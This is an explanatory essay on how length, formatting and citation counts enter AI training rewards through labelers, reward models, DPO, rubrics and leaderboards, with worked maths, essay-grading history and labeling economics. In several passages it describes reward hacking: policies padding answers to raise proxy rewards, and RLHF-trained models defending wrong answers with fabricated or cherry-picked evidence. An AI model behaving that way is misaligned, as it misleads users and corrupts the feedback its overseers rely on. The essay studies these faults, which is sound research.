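# Why length, formatting and citation counts keep returning as measures of usefulness in AI reward design

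## How judgements of usefulness become training rewards

Developers train language models in two broad stages. In the first, pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text. In the second, post-training, developers adjust the model so that its answers are useful to users. A program can check some answers, such as a sum or a piece of code. Most questions allow no such check, so developers ask a person or another language model to judge which of several answers is better. They turn these judgements into a number, the reward, and train the model to produce answers that receive higher rewards. The best-known version of this method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

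Researchers have known for years that such judgements favour features anyone could count without reading the answer closely: length, headings, bullet points and citations. Developers have corrected for these features several times, but the features keep returning in new kinds of reward.

### One prompt, two answers

Suppose someone asks how long a hard-boiled egg keeps in the refrigerator. One model replies, "About a week," which is correct and all the person wanted to know. Another model writes 300 words under three headings, with bullet points on containers, peeling and signs of spoilage, and eight citations, two of which lead to pages about raw eggs. The same answer appears in the fourth bullet. A labeler, someone a company pays to compare or score answers, has a queue of such pairs and spends forty seconds on this one. The labeler picks the long answer because it looks as if more work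 went into it and nothing in it is visibly wrong.

The scene is invented, but experiments support parts of it. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) gave people chatbot answers with zero, one or five citations. Citations raised trust even when the researchers had chosen them at random, and trust fell when participants checked them. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) reports an experiment in which longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Both experiments measured trust or confidence rather than choices between two answers, so they make the labeler's decision plausible but don't show how often labelers make it.

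A *richness proxy* is a countable surface feature of an answer that stands in for its usefulness. The four forms are length, verbosity, formatting and the number of citations. Verbosity is text that adds nothing, so it differs from length. A full proof is longer than a sketch of one without being verbose, and a three-sentence answer is short but verbose if it makes the same point three times. Correcting for either is hard in large part because a word count doesn't distinguish them.

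In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) tested whether language models prefer longer answers even when the extra length adds no information. They took 23 answers containing a numbered list, had GPT-4 rephrase each list without adding anything new, and put the rephrased list before the original, so that five items became ten. They then asked three language models which version was better. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 preferred the longer version 91.3% of the time, while GPT-4 preferred it only 8.7% of the time.

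Research on automated judges has separate names for the biases toward formatting and citations. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) defines "beauty bias" as a preference for pleasing formatting even when the content is incorrect, and "authority bias" as a preference for answers with citations or authoritative references regardless of correctness. The nearest umbrella term is "chattiness", which Nathan Lambert uses in the Manning edition of his RLHF textbook for growing length together with habits such as heavy formatting.

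### From a choice to a score

RLHF relies on preference data, which records a prompt, two answers to it, and which answer a judge preferred. Lambert's *Preference Data*, a chapter of the same textbook, explains that comparisons are collected because telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one. The judge only picks the better of the two answers, so the preferred answer may still be wrong.

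The amount of thought behind each record varies enormously, but the record doesn't show it. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) describes an OpenAI system that searched the web and wrote answers with references. Labelers had a procedure for comparing two answers. They read both answers and their references, rated the trustworthiness of the sources, marked how well each claim was supported, and finally rated overall usefulness. A comparison took about ten minutes on average. For most of the project, though, every step before the final rating was optional nine times out of ten. Training used only the final rating, with "much better" and "better" merged, so each comparison was reduced to better, worse or equal. (The team also tried training on some of the other annotations and got no significant gain in accuracy.) The data were the same whether a labeler chose an answer for its accuracy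 or for its bullet points. Countable features can therefore first enter through **the judge**.

To turn choices into scores, developers use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952. Give answer A a score $r_A$ and answer B a score $r_B$. The probability that a judge prefers A is then

$$P(A \text{ preferred}) = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-(r_A - r_B))}$$

If A scores 2.5 and B scores 1.5, the difference is 1. Since exp(−1) is about 0.37, the probability that A is preferred is 1/1.37, or about 73%. Equal scores give 50%. Only the difference matters, so adding ten points to both scores doesn't change the probability.

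Developers run the formula backwards. They have the choices and want the scores, so they train a reward model, a model that gives any answer a single score. It usually starts as a copy of the language model with its final layer replaced by one that outputs a single number. Training adjusts it to minimise

$$-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$$

averaged over all the pairs, where σ is the Bradley–Terry curve above. When the chosen answer leads by one point the loss is 0.31. When it trails by one point the loss is 1.31.

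A reward model can lower this loss by using any feature that separates chosen answers from rejected ones. Suppose labelers picked the longer answer in 60 of every 100 pairs. A reward model that could see only which answer was longer would do best by scoring the longer one about 0.41 points higher, the gap at which the formula yields 60%. A real reward model has the whole text, but length is much easier to extract from it than accuracy. More data of the same kind may not help. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, point out that many different reward functions explain the same comparisons, however many there are, so a spurious feature can be indistinguishable from one that matters. Length bias can therefore also enter through the reward model, which can give length more weight than the labelers did.

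### From a score to a trained model

The language model in training is called the policy. In reinforcement learning it writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm (for years the usual one was proximal policy optimization, or PPO) makes high-scoring answers more likely. Left alone, this process drifts into strange text that happens to score well. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, an OpenAI project on summarising Reddit posts, write the full reward for answer *y* to prompt *x* as

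$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here π(*y*|*x*) is the probability that the policy gives the answer, π_start is the same probability under the starting model, and β sets the weight of the penalty for drifting from that model. On average the penalty equals the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. Stiennon and colleagues use the penalty to keep the policy from collapsing onto one kind of answer and to keep answers close to those the reward model was trained on.

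Neither job is specific to length. The penalty limits how far the policy moves but leaves the direction to the reward, so much of that movement can be toward writing more. In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues tried to limit the influence of length by using only posts whose human-written summaries ran from 24 to 48 tokens (words or pieces of words), but their trained models wrote longer summaries anyway. For their largest model, length differences explained about a third of the advantage over ordinary supervised training. After they controlled for length, labelers still preferred its summaries to the human ones about 65% of the time, so most of the gain came from something other than length.

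Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced, removes the separate reward model. Their derivation starts from a known result: the policy that maximises the penalised reward gives each answer a probability proportional to

$$\pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)\, \exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$$

Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)} + \text{a term that depends only on the prompt}$$

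Both answers in a pair share a prompt, so the last term cancels when this expression is substituted into the Bradley–Terry formula, leaving a formula that depends only on the policy and the starting model. Developers can then train the policy directly on the preference pairs, with the policy itself serving as the reward model. Training raises the probability of chosen answers relative to rejected ones, with the largest adjustments where the policy currently has the order wrong.

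Training the policy directly on the labels is simpler and takes less compute, but it does not filter them. If labelers favored long answers, the policy learns to favor them too. Training can also amplify that preference. *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) reports that RLHF-trained models become more verbose than the length gap between preferred and rejected answers would explain, so **the training algorithm** is another point where length bias can enter.

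A third method does not change the policy's weights. In best-of-N selection, the model writes N answers to a prompt and the reward model picks the one to show. Nakano and colleagues used up to 64. Labelers preferred the selected answers of their largest model to its ordinary answers 68% of the time, but preferred answers from reinforcement learning against the same reward model only 58% of the time. If the reward model favors citations, however, choosing among 64 answers partly means choosing the one with the most citations.

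### Model judges and written criteria

Human comparisons are slow and expensive, so developers increasingly replace the human with an LLM judge, a large language model that compares or grades answers. Zheng and colleagues made the early case for this. They had LLM judges choose between two answers, score one answer alone, and grade an answer against a reference solution. GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as humans agreed with each other.

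High agreement with humans is weaker evidence that a judge is reliable when the humans themselves favour length, since the judge can match them partly by sharing that preference. Passing the padded-list test doesn't rule out a length bias either. GPT-4 mostly passed it, yet *Disentangling Length from Quality* describes GPT-4 as an evaluator with strong preferences for length. More recent judges differ from one another. *Judging the Judges* (2026) compared several on answers expanded with filler. Three preferred the longer version, a Claude model slightly preferred the shorter, and GPT-4o was close to neutral. When the shorter answer was a truncated one, every judge usually picked the complete version, as it should. A developer who swaps one judge for another may therefore unintentionally change the size of the length bias, or even its direction.

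An LLM judge can also work from a rubric, a written list of weighted criteria for one prompt. The judge then acts as a verifier, checking only whether the answer meets each criterion. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) give the usual formula in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. The score is the combined weight of the desirable criteria that the answer meets and the undesirable ones that it avoids, divided by the total weight of all the criteria. It lies between 0 and 1, and reinforcement learning proceeds as before.

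A rubric looks like a cure for hurried judgement, because it states in advance what matters. Here is a made-up but reasonable one for the egg question:

| Criterion | Weight | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| States that the egg keeps for about a week | 5 | met | met |
| Explains how to store it | 2 | not met | met |
| Describes signs of spoilage | 2 | not met | met |
| Is concise | 1 | met | not met |
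| **Reward** | | **0.6** | **0.9** |

The long answer wins again, although nobody was rushed and the verifier made no error. The low weight on concision matches practice. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) had a language model write rubrics in four categories: essential, important, optional and pitfall. Its instructions put completeness under "important" and concision under "optional", to be included only "if brevity is valued". Criteria for undesirable features could counter this by penalising padding or irrelevant citations, but the datasets that Mahmoud and colleagues used contain none. When every criterion describes something an answer should include, another paragraph can earn credit and rarely loses any. So **the written criteria** are another way for length to affect the reward, even though none of them calls for a long answer.

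### Rankings

The last point of entry is **the ranking**. Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a public website where anyone can put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer before seeing the models' names. Voters are unpaid and judge by whatever standard they like. The site's operators fit the Bradley–Terry formula to the votes, with one score per model instead of one per answer, and rank the models by score on a leaderboard. The leaderboard doesn't train models directly, but it gives developers a reason to release whichever version of a model wins votes. In *Lecture 9*, a 2026 lecture to accompany the textbook, Lambert observes that average Arena users keep preferring longer, complete answers.

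An analyst can partly correct for length by adding a term to the same formula for the difference in length between the two answers, estimating its size from the votes, and then ranking the models as if their answers had been equally long. This is called length control, or style control when the extra terms also cover formatting. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) used such terms to study votes on search assistants and found positive coefficients for both length and number of citations. These coefficients describe associations, because a longer answer may also be a better one and the formula has no separate measure of quality.

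### The returns, 2021 to 2026

*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021) had labelers judge each summary against its own length budget, to prevent a systematic preference for longer ones. The same year, Nakano and colleagues warned that their procedure encouraged models to cherry-pick references labelers would find convincing. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT in 2022, it admitted that the model was "often excessively verbose", partly because trainers preferred longer answers that looked more comprehensive. Singhal, Xu and colleagues found in *A Long Way to Go* (2023) that a reward based on length alone reproduced most of the measured gains from RLHF. The automated leaderboard AlpacaEval adopted a length correction in 2024, after small models had posted implausibly high scores. In 2025, Meta entered a special version of Llama 4 Maverick in Arena that wrote long, emoji-filled answers,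 and Search Arena's voters favoured answers with more citations even when the citations were irrelevant. In 2026, Mahmoud and colleagues found that training on rubrics made answers more complete but less accurate and less concise, and Lamparth and colleagues found that a length penalty shortened answers but made the model overconfident.

Four explanations could account for why this fault keeps returning even though so many people have noticed it. Longer and better-sourced answers may really be more useful, in which case part of the bias is justified. Checking an answer may take so much effort that judges rely on what they can see at a glance. Training may amplify a small preference in the data. Competition for rankings may keep the proxies in use long after developers have recognised them.

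## The view that longer and better-sourced answers really are more useful

One argument that longer answers really are more useful is that a prompt reveals little about the person who wrote it. The egg question seemed to have one short answer, but the person asking may have already peeled the eggs or left them on the counter overnight without mentioning it. A few people who ask will need a paragraph on storage, and most can skip it in a second or two, or faster if it has a heading. A writer who doesn't know the reader can sensibly write for several possible readers, and formatting reduces the time each of them spends on parts they don't need.

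*Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), by researchers at Meta and New York University, argues more generally that many requests have no definite right length. A request for information about the tennis player Coco Gauff might call for a few sentences or several pages, depending, for example, on whether the reader is on a phone or a laptop. The paper also includes one model's replies to a request for help with handwriting. Under a 20-word limit, the model cheerfully agreed to help in 12 words but gave no advice, while under an 80-word limit it gave three tips.

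Presentation may also be part of what people want. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang write in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena* that "it's not just what you say, but how you say it". They found that length was the dominant style factor in Arena votes, but conceded that length and quality may go together, because working through a reasoning problem step by step makes an answer both longer and better.

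Ordinary users also strongly prefer longer answers. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a leaderboard built from votes that people cast during their own conversations, which then continued from the winning answer. An answer 2,000 tokens longer than its rival won 67% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens shorter won 20%. Users also preferred richer formatting. These results fit the view that such answers are more useful, but users also preferred answers that took longer to load, even though waiting doesn't benefit them. Scale AI suggests that people subconsciously read the delay as a sign of thorough work, but says an unmeasured factor could also explain the preference. If the suggestion is right, users cast at least some of these votes for the appearance of effort.

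### Length by type of request

If voters simply liked longer answers, they should like them about equally for every kind of request. Search Arena provides a way to check this, because Miroyan and colleagues sorted its prompts by what the user was trying to do. They gathered 12,652 votes on search assistants between March and May 2025. Each voter judged answers to their own question, which matters because only they knew what the answer was for.

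The length coefficient was 0.334 over all prompts but only 0.156 on factual lookups. In the Bradley–Terry formula, if two models are otherwise equal, one unit of the normalised length difference gives the longer answer a 58% chance of winning overall but only 54% on lookups. Lookups made up just 19% of the prompts. The others asked for things like analysis, recommendations and creative writing. The models already adjusted their length to the task, averaging 168 words for a lookup, 393 for an analysis and 423 for a creative piece.

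The best evidence for this view in voting data is that voters seem to want more length where the task has more room for it. It isn't conclusive, because the coefficient on lookups is still positive, and extra length should help least there. The coefficient may also be smaller for lookups because voters can often check a date or a name quickly, so they rely less on length as a clue. The same votes give less support to the claim about sourcing, since voters also rewarded irrelevant citations.

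Researchers can also test whether length carries real information by suppressing its influence on a reward model. In *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on the WebGPT comparisons. An ordinary model agreed with the labelers on 62.2% of pairs, and two methods that suppress the influence of length lowered agreement to 59.1% and 57.9%. On the pairs where people had preferred the longer answer, the failure rate rose from 19% to about 45%.

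So length was telling the reward model something about what people wanted. It was also drowning out everything else. On the pairs Bu and colleagues class as length-neutral, where the longer answer had no such advantage, the ordinary reward model failed 64% of the time, and a coin would have done better. A third version, which estimated from the prompt how much length ought to count, reached 63.2%. That is a small improvement, but it is what one would expect if the value of length depends on the request. (Success here means agreement with labelers. The experiment can show that people wanted the longer answers, but not that they were right to.)

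### Length as information

Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, offer an account of why length wins. They split the quality that a judge sees in an answer *z* to an instruction *x* into two parts:

$$Q(z \mid x) \propto D(z \mid x) + H(z \mid x)$$

*D* is desirability, the probability that the judge will accept the answer. It depends on qualities such as correctness, consistency and tone, but not on length. *H* is information mass, the amount of information in the answer, measured by conditional entropy. Repeating a paragraph makes an answer longer without adding information. On this account, judges prefer longer answers because they usually contain more information.

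Their experiments used the 805 instructions of AlpacaEval, and GPT-4 both wrote the reference answers and judged the comparisons. First they changed desirability while holding information roughly constant. GPT-4's answer repeated three times lost to a single copy more often than it won. Answers full of broad, unrelated detail also lost, as did illogical, biased and toxic ones. Then they left desirability unchanged and varied the information. GPT-4's answers won 16% of comparisons against its normal answers when it was told to be concise, and 66% when it was told to be detailed.

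Human judges also preferred detailed answers. Hu and colleagues had 25 professionals and researchers with expertise in language models judge the same material as GPT-4. Detailed answers won 62% of the time and concise ones 11%. If anything, the humans were harder on concise answers than GPT-4 was.

The team also had GPT-4 answer every instruction within five different word limits, and compared the results with its normal answers, which averaged 364 words:

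| Average length (words) | Information (entropy) | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 146 | 364 | 21% |
| 355 | 414 | 47% |
| 541 | 435 | 63% |
| 708 | 447 | 71% |
| 913 | 456 | 67% |

Lengthening answers from 146 to 355 words added about 51 units of entropy, but a similar increase from 708 to 913 words added only about 9, and the win rate fell. Hu and colleagues suggest that very long answers become less desirable, for instance because they are less consistent.

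These results show that GPT-4, at least, wasn't judging answers by word count alone, but they don't show that it preferred more useful answers. Entropy goes up when an answer contains something new, whether or not anyone asked for it. In one of the paper's examples, which asked whether a tweet was offensive, GPT-4 chose a very long discussion of context and nuance, while the human participants chose the shorter answer because the question didn't warrant a long one.

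A more informative answer can also be wrong. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) finds that models judging answers about images lean toward the more informative answer even when the image contradicts it. In the original data, the more informative answer was the wrong one in 32% of pairs, and the judges were right more than 65% of the time. When the researchers removed pairs until the more informative answer was wrong in half of those left, the same judges' accuracy dropped to slightly above guessing.

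Reward models can fail in a similar way on length alone. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues accept the split between desirability and information. In *One Bias After Another* (2026), they tested five reward models on school maths problems, where padding a correct answer doesn't make it more correct. Each problem came with a correct answer (171 words on average), a wrong one (184 words) and a padded correct one (477 words). The oldest reward model did no better than chance at telling the normal correct answer from the wrong one, but it picked the padded correct answer at a high rate because that answer was longer. Several newer reward models, trained on data curated against verbosity, had the opposite bias and preferred short wrong answers to long correct ones.

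### Sixty years of grading essays by length

Researchers in education have argued over the same question since the 1960s. Ellis Page's *Statistical and Linguistic Strategies in the Computer Grading of Essays* describes a project that began at the University of Connecticut in December 1964. Page separated what a teacher cares about, such as apt word choice, from what a computer of the time could count, such as the share of uncommon words. Page called the first kind of variable a *trin*, for intrinsic, and the second a *prox*, for approximation.

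At least four teachers graded each of 272 high-school essays, and Page's program measured 30 "proxes", his term for measurable features that stand in for writing quality. Length in words correlated 0.32 with the teachers' grades, the number of commas 0.34, and variation in word length 0.53. All 30 proxes combined had a correlation of 0.71. Page then fitted the weights on half the essays and used them to grade the other half. He printed the correlations among five judges, four teachers and the program, and asked in the heading which one was the computer. The correlations ranged from 0.44 to 0.61, and the program didn't stand out. Page was still content with the approach three decades later, when he told Education Week (1995) that "the proxes do a good job".

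Length was a fair sign of quality in essays that students wrote without thinking about the scoring program, but how much it reveals depends heavily on the conditions. Les Perelman's *Construct Validity, Length, Score, and Time in Holistically Graded Writing Assessments* compiles results from several tests. Length accounted for 40–60% of the variation in scores when students had 25 minutes, about 20% when they had an hour, and 10% or less when they had 72 hours. In one set of untimed psychology essays with a 1,250-word limit, it accounted for 1.7%. A plausible reason is that anyone can fill a page in three days, but only a student with something to say can do it in 25 minutes. A language model can fill a page on any subject in seconds, so it is more like the student with three days.

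The link gets weaker still once writers know what the program counts. Educational Testing Service (ETS), which runs the Graduate Record Examination, studied this early on in its own grading program, e-rater. Powers, Burstein and colleagues (2001), in *Stumping E-Rater*, reported ways the program could misjudge essays if it were the only grader. Powers, Burstein and colleagues (2014), in *Stumping e-rater*, a short later account of that work, note that ETS then added flags for such essays.

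*The BABEL Generator and E-Rater* (Perelman, 2020) describes a program that Perelman and three undergraduates wrote in 2014 to turn one to three keywords into a nonsense essay. One sentence reads "Gravity catalyzes brains to transmit pendulums to remuneration." Perelman submitted 38 of these essays to ETS's paid practice site, which used e-rater. Sixteen got the top score of 6, and 14 of those were between 950 and 999 words long, just under the site's limit. ETS later built a detector for the generator's output, but e-rater still gave many of the flagged essays moderate to high scores.

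No student could have used the generator in an exam, so it proves only that e-rater could be exploited. There are signs that people did exploit it. E-rater scored essays from mainland China more than half a point higher, on average, than human graders did. ETS researchers quoted by Perelman suggested this might be because coaching schools there had students memorise long, well-formed passages. Human graders recognised that these were somewhat off topic, but e-rater did not detect this.

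A modern reward model takes in far more of a text than e-rater could, so it should be harder to fool with gibberish. But a policy in training has many more chances to fool it than a student has with e-rater, because the policy gets a score for every answer it submits, while a student takes the exam a few times at most.

### When length becomes the target

The essay graders relied on a correlation that held for one population of texts, then applied it to texts written to raise the score. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking in terms of this problem. A reward is a reasonable proxy if it correlates with the true reward over the behaviour of some starting policy. Reward hacking occurs when a policy trained on the proxy ends up with less true reward than the starting policy had. In traffic control, for example, average speed is a good proxy for short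 commutes as long as people drive normally. In all five environments the paper studied, including RLHF, proxy and true reward correlated at the start, but training on the proxy alone broke the correlation and left the true reward lower than before.

This can happen even if the original correlation is strong, because behaviour that the starting policy almost never shows has almost no effect on that correlation. Suppose that every useful point in an answer takes 50 words and is worth 1 to the reader. Ordinary answers contain one to four such points and no padding, so they run from 50 to 200 words, and length predicts value perfectly. A reward model trained on these answers gives a reward of 1 per 50 words and scores them all correctly.

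Suppose we train a policy on that reward. Each useful point is harder to find than the last, so the first takes 0.2 units of effort, the second 0.4, the third 0.6 and the fourth 0.8. Effort here can stand for how far the model moves from its usual habits, which the training penalty discourages. Fifty words of padding always take 0.5 units of effort, and they lower the answer's value by 0.2 because the reader has to read them. The model adds whatever takes the least effort.

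| Length (words) | Reward | Value of an ordinary answer | What the trained policy writes | Value of its answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 1 | 1 useful point | 1.0 |
| 100 | 2 | 2 | 2 useful points | 2.0 |
| 150 | 3 | 3 | 2 points, 50 words of padding | 1.8 |
| 200 | 4 | 4 | 2 points, 100 words of padding | 1.6 |
| 400 | 8 | none this long | 2 points, 300 words of padding | 0.8 |

Up to 100 words, length and value rise together. Beyond that, padding is easier than adding a third point, and every further 50 words raises the model's net reward by 0.5 while making the answer worse. The reward model scores the 400-word answer four times as high as the 100-word one, though the reader gets less than half as much from it. The developer could not have detected this problem from the original data, because no ordinary answer had any padding.

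An answer can also have more citations without being better. Lamparth and colleagues cite work in which models trained by RLHF learned to defend wrong answers with fabricated or cherry-picked evidence. Human approval rose, but correctness barely changed.

The example exaggerates, since effort is the only limit it places on training. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that keeping the policy close enough to its starting point guarantees some improvement in the true reward, and that a stronger correlation lets the policy move further. Real training can stay within that limit. Hu and colleagues compared three sizes of the open model Tülu 2 before and after DPO. Answers became about 40% longer, and the win rate rose by 4.7 to 8.3 points. When they matched the reference answers for length, the gain was still 3.2 to 7.0 points. The comparison is rough because the two tests used different reference answers,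 but it suggests that added length doesn't explain most of the improvement.

In the invented example, a developer could fix the reward by subtracting a little over 0.5 for every 50 words of padding. Padding would no longer raise the reward, and the model would go on to the third and fourth useful points. Subtracting the same amount for every 50 words of any kind would also prevent padding, but the model would stop after two useful points. The first fix is better, but it requires a judge who reads the answer closely enough to tell padding from content.

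## The view that checking an answer costs too much

Checking an answer takes minutes of close reading, and telling true claims from false ones usually means looking something up as well. A labeler can see length, headings and citations in about a second. A labeler who wants to pick the more useful answer may still pick the longer one, because length is one of the few differences they have had time to confirm.

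On this view, the bias arises mostly because checking takes the labeler's time, the developer has to pay for that time, and the finished label looks the same whether or not anyone checked. If so, countable features should lose influence wherever checking takes less time or money. Some evidence fits this prediction. Search Arena's voters gave length less weight on easily checked lookups, and people in the experiment by Ding and colleagues trusted answers less when they checked the citations.

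### How long labelers get

Google's labelers, whom the company calls raters, work for outside contractors. In 2023 Insider spoke to some whose job was to pick the better of two chatbot answers, and Search Engine Land's *Google search quality raters shift focus to chatbot response rating* summarises what they said. They had between 60 seconds and several minutes for each task. On technical subjects they often guessed, because they had no time to find out which answer was right. One described the problem as "Three hours of research to complete a 60-second task".

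In *Google's Bard A.I. chatbot is being trained by contractors*, Alba (2023) reported on internal documents that set deadlines as short as three minutes for auditing an answer. Some raters earned as little as $14 an hour, and they judged answers about medication doses and state laws without any training in medicine or law. Under the guidelines, raters were to check for misleading content using their own knowledge or a quick web search. The instructions for rating helpfulness included the line "You do not need to perform a rigorous fact check". One sample answer about who Michael Jackson was dated the film *Moonwalker* to 1983 instead of 1988, which raters were to treat as a minor error.

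The instruction makes sense for that question, because hardly anyone asks who Michael Jackson was to learn when a film came out. But a rater who follows it across thousands of answers is mostly rating what is visible on the page. Google told Alba that some of these workers may have been rating tone and presentation, not accuracy, and that ratings don't directly affect what its models write. It also disputed rater Ed Stackhouse's claim that an automated system flagged people for working too slowly. Stackhouse had already warned Congress in a letter that the pace could make the chatbot "dangerous".

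Two years later the time limits were longer but still tight. The Guardian reported in September 2025 that the timer on Google raters' tasks had dropped from 30 minutes to 15, for answers of about 500 words. Pay had changed little. *The Human Workforce Behind AI Wants a Union* (Fraizer, 2025) found that generalist raters at GlobalLogic, a Google contractor, started at $16 an hour. "Super raters", most of whom had a master's degree or a doctorate, got $20 or more for the same kind of work.

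All of this comes from one company's supply chain, and several of the workers who spoke to reporters were in disputes with their employers about organising. Still, the accounts come from different contractors and different years, and they all describe workers running out of time before they finished checking.

### What fifteen minutes buys

Suppose a labeler has 15 minutes to compare two 500-word answers, each making 20 factual claims. Reading both takes 4 minutes at an ordinary 250 words a minute. If looking up a claim takes 2 minutes, the remaining 11 minutes are enough to check about five of the forty claims.

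Suppose one of the forty claims is false and the labeler picks claims at random to check. The last column uses the GlobalLogic starting wage.

| Time per pair | Claims checked | Chance of checking the false one | Cost in wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | none (a quarter of the text read) | 0% | $0.27 |
| 3 minutes | none (three quarters read) | 0% | $0.80 |
| 15 minutes | 5 | 12.5% | $4.00 |
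| 30 minutes | 13 | 32.5% | $8.00 |
| 84 minutes | 40 | 100% | $22.40 |

Cutting the labeler's time limit from 30 minutes to 15 reduces the number of checked claims by more than half, because reading takes 4 minutes either way. With a 3-minute limit, the labeler can't finish reading but can still see which answer is longer and which has more citations.

Length also makes an answer harder to check in a fixed time, even though the longer answer looks more thorough. Suppose one of the two answers doubles to 1,000 words and 40 claims. Reading both now takes 6 minutes, which leaves time to check four of the sixty claims, so the chance of catching any particular false claim drops from 12.5% to about 7%.

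The example is too pessimistic in one respect, because good labelers go straight to whatever looks wrong instead of picking claims at random. Some errors, such as an answer that contradicts itself, can be caught without looking anything up. On the other hand, 2 minutes is an optimistic estimate for checking a drug interaction or a point of state law, and the example leaves out relevance. Someone has to open eight pages to decide whether eight citations support the sentences they follow.

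### What developers pay

Labels are expensive even when they involve little checking. In *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, Zhu and Kang added up 2024 revenue estimates for the large labeling companies and compared the total with the reported cost of the computing used to train leading models released that year, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1. The labeling total was about 3.1 times the computing cost. The comparison is uneven because the computing figure covers only final training runs, leaving out data centres and earlier research, while the revenue figure includes everything the labeling companies sold.

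One of Zhu and Kang's case studies is SkyRL-SQL, a project that trained a model to turn questions into database queries. The project spent $360 on computing. Zhu and Kang estimate that its 600 training examples cost about $60,000, or $100 each. Even at a tenth of that price, the examples would have cost about 17 times as much as the computing.

Spending has grown a great deal since. Mercor is a San Francisco company that recruits professionals to write and grade training data. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), citing The Information, reports that Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than a year earlier, and that about two-thirds of its revenue goes to contractors. *AI unicorn Mercor acquires Deeptune after founder Brendan Foody backed the startup* (Lazarus, 2026) reports that the company put its annual recurring revenue at $2 billion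 in July. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) reports that Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, or roughly $133 each. These figures roughly agree, since two-thirds of $2 billion a year is about $3.7 million a day. A much less direct source, EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training*, repeats a Forbes estimate that the six largest Chinese AI labs spend about $500 million a year with American labeling firms.

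Expert time accounts for some of the growth. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* compares the hourly rates that platforms advertise. On December 4, 2026, the median rate for work in law, medicine and finance ran from $24 on the worst-paying platform to $300 on the best, for jobs open to US residents. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) found recruiters offering $400 an hour for a civil rights attorney. (Advertised rates don't show how many hours anyone gets.)

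Developers spend billions of dollars on human data, but increasingly on something other than comparisons of answers, so the total doesn't show that they can afford to have answers checked. 虎嗅's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), a report on the Chinese data industry, describes a shift from labeling toward whole tasks that come with a simulated workplace and a way to test the result. A record of a user's actions in an app can sell for 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (about $150 to $440), and a complete record of a piece of office work for around 10,000 yuan. Much of the new money seems to be going where a result can be tested. Open-ended questions, where no test can settle which answer is more useful, are left with whatever judgement the remaining budget can pay for.

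Lambert describes a smaller contract for preference data as worth about $500,000, with data delivered in weekly batches over six weeks. Suppose labelers receive two-thirds of the money, as at Mercor, and the pairs are like those in the example above. The contract would then pay for about 83,000 comparisons at 15 minutes each and $16 an hour. It would pay for about 15,000 if the labelers checked every claim, and 595 if civil rights attorneys did so at $400 an hour.

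A developer could reasonably choose the 83,000 comparisons over the 595, because preference data has to cover every kind of request the model will get, and 595 comparisons cover very few. But the labels would then come from people who verified at most an eighth of what they read.

### What developers can see

The choice would be easier if a developer could see how much care its paid labelers put into each label. But preference data doesn't record this, and timing logs help only a little, because ten minutes on an answer could mean that the labeler was checking sources or had left the tab open.

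Developers mostly find out whether the data they buy is useful by training on it, which takes time. In Lambert's account, teams spend the first weeks of a contract on calibration and expect to throw out a larger share of the early batches. They hope to see the model improve by week four or five. A team new to the work may see no improvement and still have to keep collecting data because the contract hasn't ended. Vendors sometimes deliver what they agreed to only after the customer threatens legal or financial action. Lambert thinks developers have probably "wasted" millions of dollars on data that was never used in a final model, and he treats this as a normal cost of the business.

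Even from a clear result, developers can learn little about any one labeler. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, note that developers mix the work of many labelers with data from other sources, then score the trained model on dozens of measures. A fall in one score could come from any part of the mix. Chinese developers have started to run ablations, in which they train with and without a dataset and compare the results, and 虎嗅 reports that some have blacklisted vendors whose data turned out to be very poor. Developers will catch a vendor who sells very poor data this way, but they are less likely to catch one whose labelers favour long answers, because the trained model may then do better on any evaluation whose judges also favour long answers.

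A testable result also isn't guaranteed to have been checked properly. SWE-bench Verified is a set of programming problems that human developers screened for faults, and each problem has automatic tests. OpenAI has stopped using it. 虎嗅 reports that 59.4% of the 138 problems OpenAI re-examined had substantial faults. If that many faulty problems can pass screening in a field where a program marks the answers, labels on open-ended answers are unlikely to be more reliable.

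### Paying for what can be measured

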